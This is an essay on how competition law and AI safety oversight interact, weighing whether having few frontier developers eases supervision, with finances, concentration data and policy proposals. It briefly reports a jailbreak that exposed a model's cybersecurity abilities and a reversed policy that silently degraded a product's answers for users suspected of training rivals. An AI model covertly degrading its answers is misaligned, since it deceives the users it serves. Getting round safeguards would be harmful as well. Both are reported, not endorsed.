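# Competition policy and the case for keeping frontier AI in few hands

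## Competition policy, AI safety oversight and who builds frontier models

Competition policy, which Americans call antitrust, is the law and enforcement that governments use against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. AI safety oversight is much newer and less settled. It covers the tests, reports, audits and security rules by which governments and outside experts try to keep an AI developer's models from doing serious harm. Both apply to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses, and especially to frontier developers, the firms that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Competition policy is meant to increase the number of firms that can train such models. Some argue that keeping the number small is safer, because a supervisor can watch a few firms more closely than many and a few firms will feel less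 pressure to race.

### Competition law and its enforcers

The United States has three core antitrust statutes: the Sherman Act of 1890, and the Federal Trade Commission Act and the Clayton Act, both of 1914. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes their common aim as protecting the process of competition for the benefit of consumers, so that businesses have good reason to run efficiently, keep prices down and keep quality up. That aim does not include a target number of firms. It covers safety only as part of the quality a buyer receives, so it does not cover harm that a model does to people who are not customers.

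One of competition law's three branches deals with agreements between independent firms. The Sherman Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints of trade, so most partnerships and joint projects are lawful, but American courts accept no defence for rivals who fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more for these offences, and individuals up to ten years in prison. The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

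Another branch covers abuse of dominance, called monopolisation in American law. It deals with market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A firm may lawfully hold such power but may not abuse it. The European Commission's examples of abuse under Article 102 of the EU treaty include unfair prices, limits on production and a refusal to innovate at consumers' expense.

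Under the Clayton Act, US authorities can challenge a merger that may substantially lessen competition, even if no one has paid a higher price yet, and companies planning large deals must notify the government in advance. The EU has its own Merger Regulation, which LexisNexis' *EU competition regulation* lists, along with state aid, among the four main areas of EU competition law.

In the United States, the FTC shares enforcement with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The two consult before either opens an investigation, and only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private parties, who may claim three times their losses. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust suits, according to the FTC, so informal reassurance from a federal agency does not remove a company's legal risk. In the EU, a department of the European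 Commission enforces the rules together with the national authorities, according to the Commission's *Competition* page. *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (Max von Thun, 2023) notes that the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a study of the risks of concentration in foundation models in September 2023.

### Safety oversight and the externality problem

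Oversight of a frontier developer has four main parts. Before release, the firm or an outside body tests the model, often by red teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to draw out dangerous behaviour. When something goes wrong, the firm reports the incident to an authority. Outside auditors check whether the firm follows its own procedures. The firm must also guard the model against theft and misuse, especially its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Testing tends to get the most attention. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scoring scheme for AI policy, gives testing and evaluation requirements a quarter of the safety and security score, compared with 15 per cent for human oversight and accountability.

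Much of this oversight still rests on companies' promises. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework, a document describing the tests and mitigations the firm intends to apply as its models grow more capable. That number had more than doubled within the year, but the frameworks state intentions and are not evidence that the tests were done. Binding law has also begun to appear. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act, which add safety oversight to the Commission's existing role as a competition authority.

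A developer has reasons to be careful, since an accident can drive away customers, lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation. Those reasons are probably too weak, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality.

As an invented example, suppose that one more month of testing would cost a developer $200 million in lost sales and lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the firm $5 billion and everybody else $95 billion. The extra month is then worth $50 million to the firm (one per cent of $5 billion) and $1 billion to everyone together. A firm that considers only its own finances would release the model now, even though the public would prefer it to wait. In general, such a firm spends on safety until another dollar would no longer save it a dollar in expected losses, whereas the public would want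 it to count everyone's losses.

A monopolist would make the same calculation and could well reach the same answer, so competition does not cause the externality. But competition can change the inputs. If customers leave for a competitor's newer model, a month of delay costs the firm more than $200 million. If they leave for a safer competitor after an accident, the firm's own loss exceeds $5 billion. Most of the dispute is about which effect is larger, which is an empirical question.

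General statements about how firms behave are easier to find than measurements. The position paper *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) claims that frontier companies have real incentives to under-evaluate and under-report risks so they can release sooner. It argues this from market structure and does not count skipped tests. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition of the safety report makes the milder claim that economic incentives hinder transparency.

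Developers have said both that they will slow down for safety and that they must keep up with their rivals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, after Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as safety required and not to give in to business or political pressure. Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A few weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had emphasised other parts of the company's position in his reading of its prospectus. Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. The two positions are compatible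 on paper, because a company can hold a single model back until it is safe and still refuse to slow down alone. It is harder to say whether they would stay compatible once a competitor is six months ahead.

### Who builds frontier models, and who pays for them

Five American companies lead the field in late 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* profiled them in October. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which was close to a $12 billion funding round that month, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Any such list depends on the definition of a frontier developer, which laws base on computing power, revenue or both.

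Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow because it had to publish a prospectus. By the time of the filing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more conditionally promised, and Google had invested about $23 billion, with up to $20 billion more conditionally promised, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported. Anthropic has committed to paying far more for computing capacity, whether or not it uses the capacity, with at least $114.5 billion going to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It also expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from Nvidia and SpaceX's AI arm, a direct competitor, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The listing raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*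 (2026) reported. A private placement raised another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all chip or cloud companies, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

OpenAI's backers overlap heavily with those of its rival Anthropic, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, along with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing power. In November, OpenAI raised roughly $11 billion more, the first part of a round of up to $20 billion, from investors including Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Microsoft had invested earlier,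 through the $10 billion partnership that von Thun criticised in 2023 for tying OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud.

The other three rely on larger parent businesses. Google designs its own AI chips and can draw on Alphabet's revenue. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and xAI had received $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain shortly before the two companies merged, as Nairametrics reported. Meta buys its chips from Nvidia and AMD. One AMD contract is worth more than $100 billion and could give Meta about a tenth of AMD's shares, according to Sci-Tech Today's *The AI Arms Race Just Shifted Into Overdrive* (2026).

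The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to how independent they are. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Hindustan Times reported that these companies' marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that the companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

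### Concentration, rivalry and contestability

Concentration is how much of a market a few firms hold. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four firms with a quarter each score 4 × 25², or 2,500. The score is the same whether those four firms fix prices together or compete fiercely.

The index measures neither rivalry, which is how strongly a firm's gains depend on beating its competitors, nor contestability, which is how easily a newcomer or smaller firm could take business from the leaders.

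How concentrated AI appears depends heavily on what counts as the market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, uses a common index of concentration and reports scores of about 1,150 for the use of models, 1,410 for cloud computing, 4,174 for memory chips and 8,100 for chip packaging, with lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips) at the maximum. On those figures, models are the least concentrated layer. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* nonetheless calls the model market "highly oligopolistic", and cites a 74 per cent share of the global cloud market for three providers in 2023. Three firms with that combined share would score at least 1,800 on the index, so the two sources cannot be measuring the same cloud market in the same way.

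The signs of rivalry are clearer. The OECD found that a lead in quality at a given price lasts only a few months, and its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say* reports that OpenAI hurried its autumn fundraising, partly to reach investors before Anthropic's listing, and cut prices on its cheaper models.

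The evidence on contestability is mixed. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and some of the eight are newcomers. But a firm can join that group with a cheap, modest model, so the count does not measure how many frontier developers there are in the sense that worries safety researchers. At the frontier, the sums in Anthropic's prospectus are themselves a barrier to entry. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) also points out that having several applications to choose from does not make a market contestable if they all run on the same cloud, chips or model.

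Number and rivalry vary separately, and each combination has a real example:

| | Weak rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Few firms** | Lithography machines for advanced chips, where the Dutch firm ASML has almost no competitor | Frontier models, where a handful of developers fight over customers and capital |
| **Many firms** | A trade whose members fix prices or divide up territory | Language models of every grade, with 47 developers and 453 models in April 2026 |

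The lithography example comes from *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and the counts of developers and models come from the OECD. AI models appear twice in the right-hand column because frontier models are a small part of the market.

The oversight argument is about concentration, because fewer developers are less work to supervise. But the pressure to skip a month of testing comes from rivalry, which can be as fierce among four firms as among forty. Keeping the number at four might therefore make supervision easier without reducing that pressure. Counting developers can also mislead competition authorities. A fifth developer that rents its chips from one of the other four and sells through another's cloud adds less competition than an independent one would.

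An agreement among the leading developers to slow down would reduce competition between them without reducing the number of firms. Antitrust law treats agreements between competitors with the most suspicion. Fear of antitrust scrutiny may already deter frontier developers from exploring joint work on safety, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

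## The argument that fewer developers are easier to oversee

People who see a safety benefit in having few frontier developers want different things from governments. Some want regulators to use the present concentration while it lasts. Others want governments to tolerate it, by not enforcing competition law against it, or to promote it through licences and mergers. Tolerating or promoting concentration conflicts with competition policy, but using it does not, because a government can inspect the few existing firms and still sue to stop two of them merging.

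### Using, tolerating and promoting concentration

The mildest position is to make use of concentration that already exists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that short-term policy start with the frontier, partly because so few firms work there that it is "relatively legible to the law" without a large increase in state capacity. Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, expects AI to consolidate around existing gatekeepers even with pro-competition policies, and concludes that this makes strong regulation more urgent. Amodei also treats concentration as a fact and not a goal. In an exchange reported by Fortune (2026), he said that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power, but that this is very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

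Few people openly argue that regulators should tolerate concentration among AI developers. Amodei came closest in September 2026, when he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, as Miller reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Such a waiver would cover an agreement between developers but leave merger law unchanged. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

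AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* makes the plainest case for promoting concentration among AI developers. A cautious company with a clear lead could take its time, so AI Impacts favors horizontal integration, in which competitors merge or cooperate. It opposes vertical integration, in which a developer also owns its suppliers, because an independent chip maker could refuse to cooperate with a reckless developer. Antitrust law usually treats horizontal mergers more strictly than vertical ones, and AI Impacts wants to reverse that for dangerous technology.

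In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised something similar to a merger. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to avoid undue concentration of power. Its *Our principles*, from April 2026, puts that promise first.

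Governments could also reduce the number of developers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that regulators require advance approval for large training runs and let only compliant firms accumulate advanced chips. Later, the United States and its allies would run a public-private project and merge the remaining projects into it. A research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, tentatively favours a single international project.

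Requiring approval in advance does not have to reduce the number of developers. In June 2026, The Decoder reported, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, similar to American aircraft regulation. Such an agency could approve any number of developers, and would increase concentration only if the terms or cost of approval kept out newcomers who could build safely.

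### Inspectors and firms

The oversight argument has four premises: supervision costs rise with the number of developers, a regulator learns more when it knows each firm well, a small group can more easily make an agreement that others can verify, and the group will stay small long enough for these advantages to matter.

An agency with 40 inspectors can assign eight to each of five firms, but only two to each of 20. Belfield's plan relies on there being few firms. He expects frontier governance to deal with five to ten very large companies, each capable of a frontier training run only once or twice a year. The EU may rely on this too. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that the AI Act's definitions are too loose for the EU's AI Office to know where to direct its scarce resources. He thinks regulators have probably assumed they could keep track of a few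 leading companies.

But larger firms take more work to inspect. Suppose each developer needs three inspectors to learn its code, security and staff, and checking the industry's training runs takes another 20, however the runs are divided among firms. Five firms then need 5 × 3 + 20 = 35 inspectors, and 20 firms need 80. Merging two firms saves three inspectors, but checking the training runs still takes 20.

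Supervising fewer firms probably costs less, but the saving is a weak reason to give up competition. At $500,000 each, the 45 extra inspectors would cost $22.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. A shortage of qualified people would be a better reason, because money does not fix it quickly. Even then, an agency can limit its workload by setting the legal threshold high enough to cover only the most capable models, so that dozens of small developers below it would add almost no work.

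### Close knowledge, capture and comparison

Developers know much more than regulators about how their models work and what might make them safer. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) therefore recommends that developers devise safety practices and regulators judge whether they are adequate, an easier task than specifying them. Regulators would need a close working relationship with each developer to make that judgment.

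Amodei's September proposal goes further and would have each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they could check its training and safeguards "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). There are plausibly enough people to staff five such teams, but it is less clear that there are enough for 20.

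Closeness also makes regulatory capture more likely, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal that considers licensing, warns that relying on companies' expertise could bias rules in the industry's favour, and that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them. Von Thun predicted that AI giants would use their perceived expertise to get rules watered down. Having few developers adds to the problem, because an official who doubts one developer's claims has fewer others to ask, and an inspector who wants a job in the industry has fewer employers to please.

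Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill shows what a large developer may ask for. Nathan Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it was based on, and not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei has since said he opposes broad preemption of state law, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a draft is lobbying, and would become capture only if the government gave way for the company's benefit.

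Outside evaluators may have conflicts of interest too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and claims to take no money from AI companies. Part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. Neither connection shows that an evaluator has been lenient with Anthropic, but a company that chooses and pays its evaluator has obvious leverage over it.

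Amodei argues that society does not have to choose between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He is right that regulation does not have to end in capture, and many small firms can also capture a regulator through a trade association. The risk of capture depends mostly on how the regulator is set up. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has called for a technically capable government agency, backed by third-party audits and legal liability. If the agency also chose the auditors, and they were paid from a levy on the industry, no single developer could threaten to take its money elsewhere.

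A regulator that oversees fewer firms can also make fewer comparisons between them. If four developers spend eight weeks testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks and a fifth spends two, the regulator knows which one to question. If there is only one developer, the regulator must rely mostly on that developer's word for how long such testing should take. Five firms are probably enough for a regulator to spot one that tests less than the others, so most of this loss comes when the number falls to one or two.

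A regulator that compares firms also needs absolute standards, because the firms may all fall short. In 2024, Belfield cited a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND for how well a company protects its models from theft. No company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Ranking the companies would have identified the most secure one without showing that its security was also inadequate.

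Other companies can sometimes spot what a regulator has missed. In June 2026, Amazon, rather than an inspector, told US officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and another model, Mythos, and the government imposed export controls that led the company to take both offline entirely. Amazon's motives are hard to read because it is an investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor. The procedure was also unreliable, since Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury Secretary, who happened to be close to the Mythos rollout.

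### Agreements among a few firms

In a small group, each party to an agreement has fewer others to watch. Five firms form 10 pairs, and 20 firms form 190. When Amodei published his pacing proposal on 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of it within hours, according to Miller. But a public endorsement is easy to make and does not commit a company to a specific number.

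Governments were much less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Cutting the number of American developers from five to three would not have changed either response.

The literature on verification supports the claim that oversight is easier when there are fewer things to oversee, but those things are not always developers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verification will probably be much easier if only the most capable systems matter. The main threat addressed in the paper is a well-resourced state that cheats in secret, and its goal is measures strong enough to make a prohibited training run take, for example, more than 100 times as long.

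*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. It suggests that states could keep track of many of them, though monitoring chip manufacturers might be cheaper. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers.

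None of this requires the number of developers to stay at five. If ten developers all needed chips from the same few factories, governments could still monitor the factories. The conflict with competition policy may therefore be greater in chips and cloud computing than in models. Von Thun reported in 2023 that authorities in France, the Netherlands and the UK were already investigating those two markets.

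### How long the frontier will stay small

Belfield expects cost to keep the number of frontier developers small. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-2. Another increase of that size by 2030 would require a five-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which no university or start-up could raise. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped being worthwhile, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made huge data centres unnecessary.

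Caputo thought in early 2025 that this might already be happening. Developers were gaining less from larger initial training runs and more from letting models reason longer before answering. If that continued, he expected that many more companies would reach the frontier and that regulators could no longer rely on a general sense of which models mattered. By late 2026 there were still only a handful of companies at the frontier, so his warning has not yet come true. The spending on computing in Anthropic's prospectus is closer to what Belfield expected.

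Opponents of concentration also expect it to last. Von Thun (2026) argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that people can switch easily between language models but will find it harder to leave a personal agent that knows their preferences and works through their bank, email and calendar. Google, Meta and Microsoft are bundling such agents with products they already control. If von Thun is right, the market for agents could become a monopoly or oligopoly. But a company can dominate that market without being the only one able to train a dangerous model, so this sort of concentration does little to make safety oversight easier.

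Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complicate the argument. A developer usually cannot monitor how people use such a model, and no inspector can recall the copies. Once an open model matches what a closed one could do some months earlier, close supervision of the closed model's developer has only delayed unsupervised access to those abilities by those months. The delay can still be valuable. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, for instance, its developer can help others fix them before attackers get a model of similar ability.

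Open weights may also spread power less than their supporters hope. Amodei points out that people still need computing power to train and run the models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) compares them with open operating systems, which have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. Releasing weights could therefore sacrifice the safety benefits of having few frontier developers and still leave much of the power concentrated.

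### Failure, punishment and private power

Having fewer developers leaves fewer places from which someone could steal a dangerous model. If each developer had an independent 2 per cent chance of a theft each year, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 10 per cent with five developers and 33 per cent with 20. A single theft might do great damage. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

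The risk of outages and hidden defects is a reason to have more developers. Von Thun warned in 2023 that relying on a few AI and cloud providers would expose critical industries and government services to single points of failure, where one fault brings down everything that depends on it. If five suppliers have equal shares of the market, a fault at one affects a fifth of customers. Five suppliers will have more faults in total than one, so the average damage over many years could be the same, but an economy copes better with several partial failures than with one that hits every bank at once.

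A developer can also become too important to punish. Goldman (2026) reported that in March 2026 the US military was relying on Anthropic's Claude in its campaign in Iran while the Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with the company. The order to take down Fable and Mythos three months later suggests that Anthropic had not yet become too important to punish. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) judged ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable and the leading companies only months apart, so customers had other options. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, officials would have had to choose between a model with a known flaw and no frontier model at all.

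Some critics object to private concentration of power whether or not it causes an accident. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that an unregulated AI oligopoly would have undesirable economic, national security, social and political consequences. Angelo (2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has expressed deep discomfort with the "overnight" concentration of power in the industry.

Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* cites an Anthropic policy as an example of what a company can do with that power. The policy could silently degrade the answers of Anthropic's product when users appeared to be training competing systems, and Anthropic reversed it after criticism. Konwinski also thinks concentration makes AI less safe, because safety depends on many researchers finding and correcting mistakes. A few firms could in principle give thousands of outside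 researchers access, but they could also withdraw it if the findings were awkward for them.

The state may be as much of a worry as the companies when the risk is that a handful of people end up controlling the future. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance of fewer than 25 people doing so at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably obey the people who control them. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model, so the ranking of the routes to this outcome matters more than the numbers. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, because a company has to get past its own government. One of the two most likely routes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Close supervision of one or two developers should help against a company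 acting alone, but it could also make such an alliance easier to form by bringing the two sides together.

### A single developer

With only one developer, the agency could send all 40 inspectors to the same place, and no domestic competitor would press that developer to release early. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that merging all Western efforts would probably reduce racing among them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The merger might not reduce racing with China, which could respond by centralising its own work. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target.

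The losses from concentration are easier to predict. No competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, and customers would have no other supplier. AI Impacts favours mergers but admits that complete integration would make everything depend on one actor, and that others could do little if that actor were not cautious, so it wants chip makers and other suppliers to stay independent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government after a large enough jump in AI capability.

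Forethought considers safeguards such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and legally limiting the project's lobbying and its ties to the government. But these would depend on policy rather than on the need to survive competition, so a powerful project could more easily abandon them. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good.

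An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose any developer has a 20 per cent chance of being careless, inspectors catch 70 per cent of careless developers, and the government stops every one they catch. A single developer then has a 6 per cent chance of being careless and not being stopped. Now suppose there are five developers, and rivals expose half of the careless ones that inspectors miss, which the government also stops. Each developer's chance of being careless and not being stopped falls to 3 per cent, but the chance that this happens with at least one of the five is about 14 per cent.

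On those numbers the single developer is safer. But suppose that the government, having no other supplier, stops a careless sole developer in only 30 per cent of the cases that inspectors catch. The single developer's figure then rises from 6 per cent to about 16 per cent. The example leaves out racing, which might make the five developers more careless. It also treats every failure as equally harmful, which understates the single developer's risk if its failures would affect everyone.

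## Why competition authorities want more rivals

One developer could come to dominate the market without any government arranging it. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but answering one more question with it costs very little. Competition authorities worry that this will leave the market to a few companies, probably the technology giants that already own the cloud computing services. Economists and lawyers disagree about how likely that is.

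### Scale, scope, user data and the cloud

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent. A company that supplies 100 billion answers has an average cost of two cents per answer. If two companies each train a model and supply 50 billion answers, their average cost is three cents. Economists call this fall in average cost as output grows an economy of scale. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. In symbols, C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity.

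Foundation models also have economies of scope, which are savings from making several products together. Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that one company can serve many uses more cheaply than a separate company for each use could. A model that checks computer code can also plan a holiday, and adapting it to a new task costs much less than training another model.

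A popular product may also improve because it is popular. Its users' questions and corrections become training data that improves the model, and the better model attracts more users, who supply more data. If this effect is strong enough, competitors might never catch up with a company that had a small early lead.

Developers also depend on a few suppliers of chips and computing power. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a February 2024 estimate by the bank Wells Fargo that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. A cloud company with a stake in one developer could charge another developer more, or make it wait longer for chips. Lawyers call this foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying them inputs, customers or access.

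### Vipra and Korinek's two-part remedy

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly because of the costs of training, the advantages of moving first, and shortages of talent, data and computing power. They rejected a senior Google engineer's claim, in a leaked memo, that Google and OpenAI had no significant barriers to protect them. Behind the frontier, they expected intense competition, much of it from open models, and so less need for competition policy.

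Vipra and Korinek propose that antitrust authorities keep the frontier contestable by watching for predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out competitors), lobbying meant to keep newcomers out, and attempts to extend a monopoly in models into the products built on them. They also propose that regulators treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on pricing, equal access and quality. They explicitly count safety as part of quality, along with privacy and reliability. Regulators have to set quality standards because customers with no alternative cannot punish a supplier for a bad product.

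They thought concentration could improve or reduce safety. It might ease the pressure to release models early, but it would also create a single point of failure if much of the economy relied on one model. They did not conclude that governments should accept a monopoly for the sake of safety.

The abstract of the 2024 revision is more cautious, describing a frontier market that tends towards "concentration" without using the words "natural monopoly". According to the revision, training costs for the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and Google's Gemini had cost an estimated $630 million. Korinek and Vipra thought a trillion-dollar model by the end of the decade was "not inconceivable" if the trend continued.

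### The argument that AI is not a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a *Minnesota Law Review* essay, that training costs are not prohibitive relative to the size of the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for running ChatGPT and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. On those figures, a second company that duplicated the training would raise the industry's total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by about 17 per cent. Customers would be better off if competition saved them from a monopolist's mark-up of more than that.

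But the $1 billion covers only training one model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money and attribute the losses mostly to spending on research and growth. Research is a fixed cost too, because a company needs much the same research whether it has ten million users or a billion. Including it would make the industry look more like a natural monopoly than their example does.

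Their better argument is about fast followers, companies that copy frontier models a little later and more cheaply. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $100 million model would cost about $60 million after six months and $35 million after a year. A 40 per cent saving helps, but it hardly supports their claim that matching the best model six months later is "cheap".

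They also rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power can build a model that is only slightly worse. Whether customers care about the difference depends on the task. If one model gets 99 per cent of steps right and another gets 98 per cent, few people would notice the difference in a single answer. But on a task of 100 steps where any error causes failure, the first model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the second 13 per cent.

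Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data will lock in a leader. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on good practice problems, which engineers can build, than on having many users. Goldstein and Salib concede that data from real use could become important again for work such as an electrician's. Their argument does not resolve von Thun's worry about personal agents, because users may find an agent hard to leave even if its developer never trains on their data.

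Products that differ are harder to monopolise. Some people prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and may pay for both. Past entry also counts against the monopoly theory. In 2017, Google had the money, the computers and the transformer, the newly invented design behind modern language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. They did so with billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google itself, so their success suggests that newcomers can build good models, but not necessarily without incumbents' help.

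Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would do "nothing, at least for now". Narechania and Sitaraman favour utility regulation of prices and quality. Goldstein and Salib particularly oppose this because a regulator would have to choose between lines of research, and nobody knows which will succeed. They think today's level of concentration may be close to ideal for innovation, with enough profit to reward a breakthrough and enough competition to take that profit away soon afterwards. They credit this idea to the Nobel laureates Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. The theory is reasonable, but it does not imply that about four firms is the right number for AI, and the essay contains no measurement that would show it.

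Goldstein and Salib are sympathetic to slowing AI down, but they do not defend market concentration on safety grounds. They consider the two questions separate and want governments to regulate dangerous models directly.

### Changes of lead, open models and prices

The lead has changed hands more often than one would expect in a market that was becoming a monopoly. In February 2024, Korinek and Vipra compared developers' best models on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been the strongest model since its release in March 2023, scored 90.1. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0, and Anthropic came sixth with 78.5. Two years later, Goldstein and Salib wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had each had a plausible claim to the world's best model.

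These changes of lead show strong rivalry, but they are weaker evidence of contestability. xAI was a newcomer, but it had Elon Musk's money. Inflection, a start-up that ranked above Anthropic in the 2024 table, lost almost all its staff to Microsoft the same year. A good model also does not bring customers straight away. Products built on OpenAI's models took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI in 2023 and Google's took 7 per cent, although Google nearly matched GPT-4 on the test by December.

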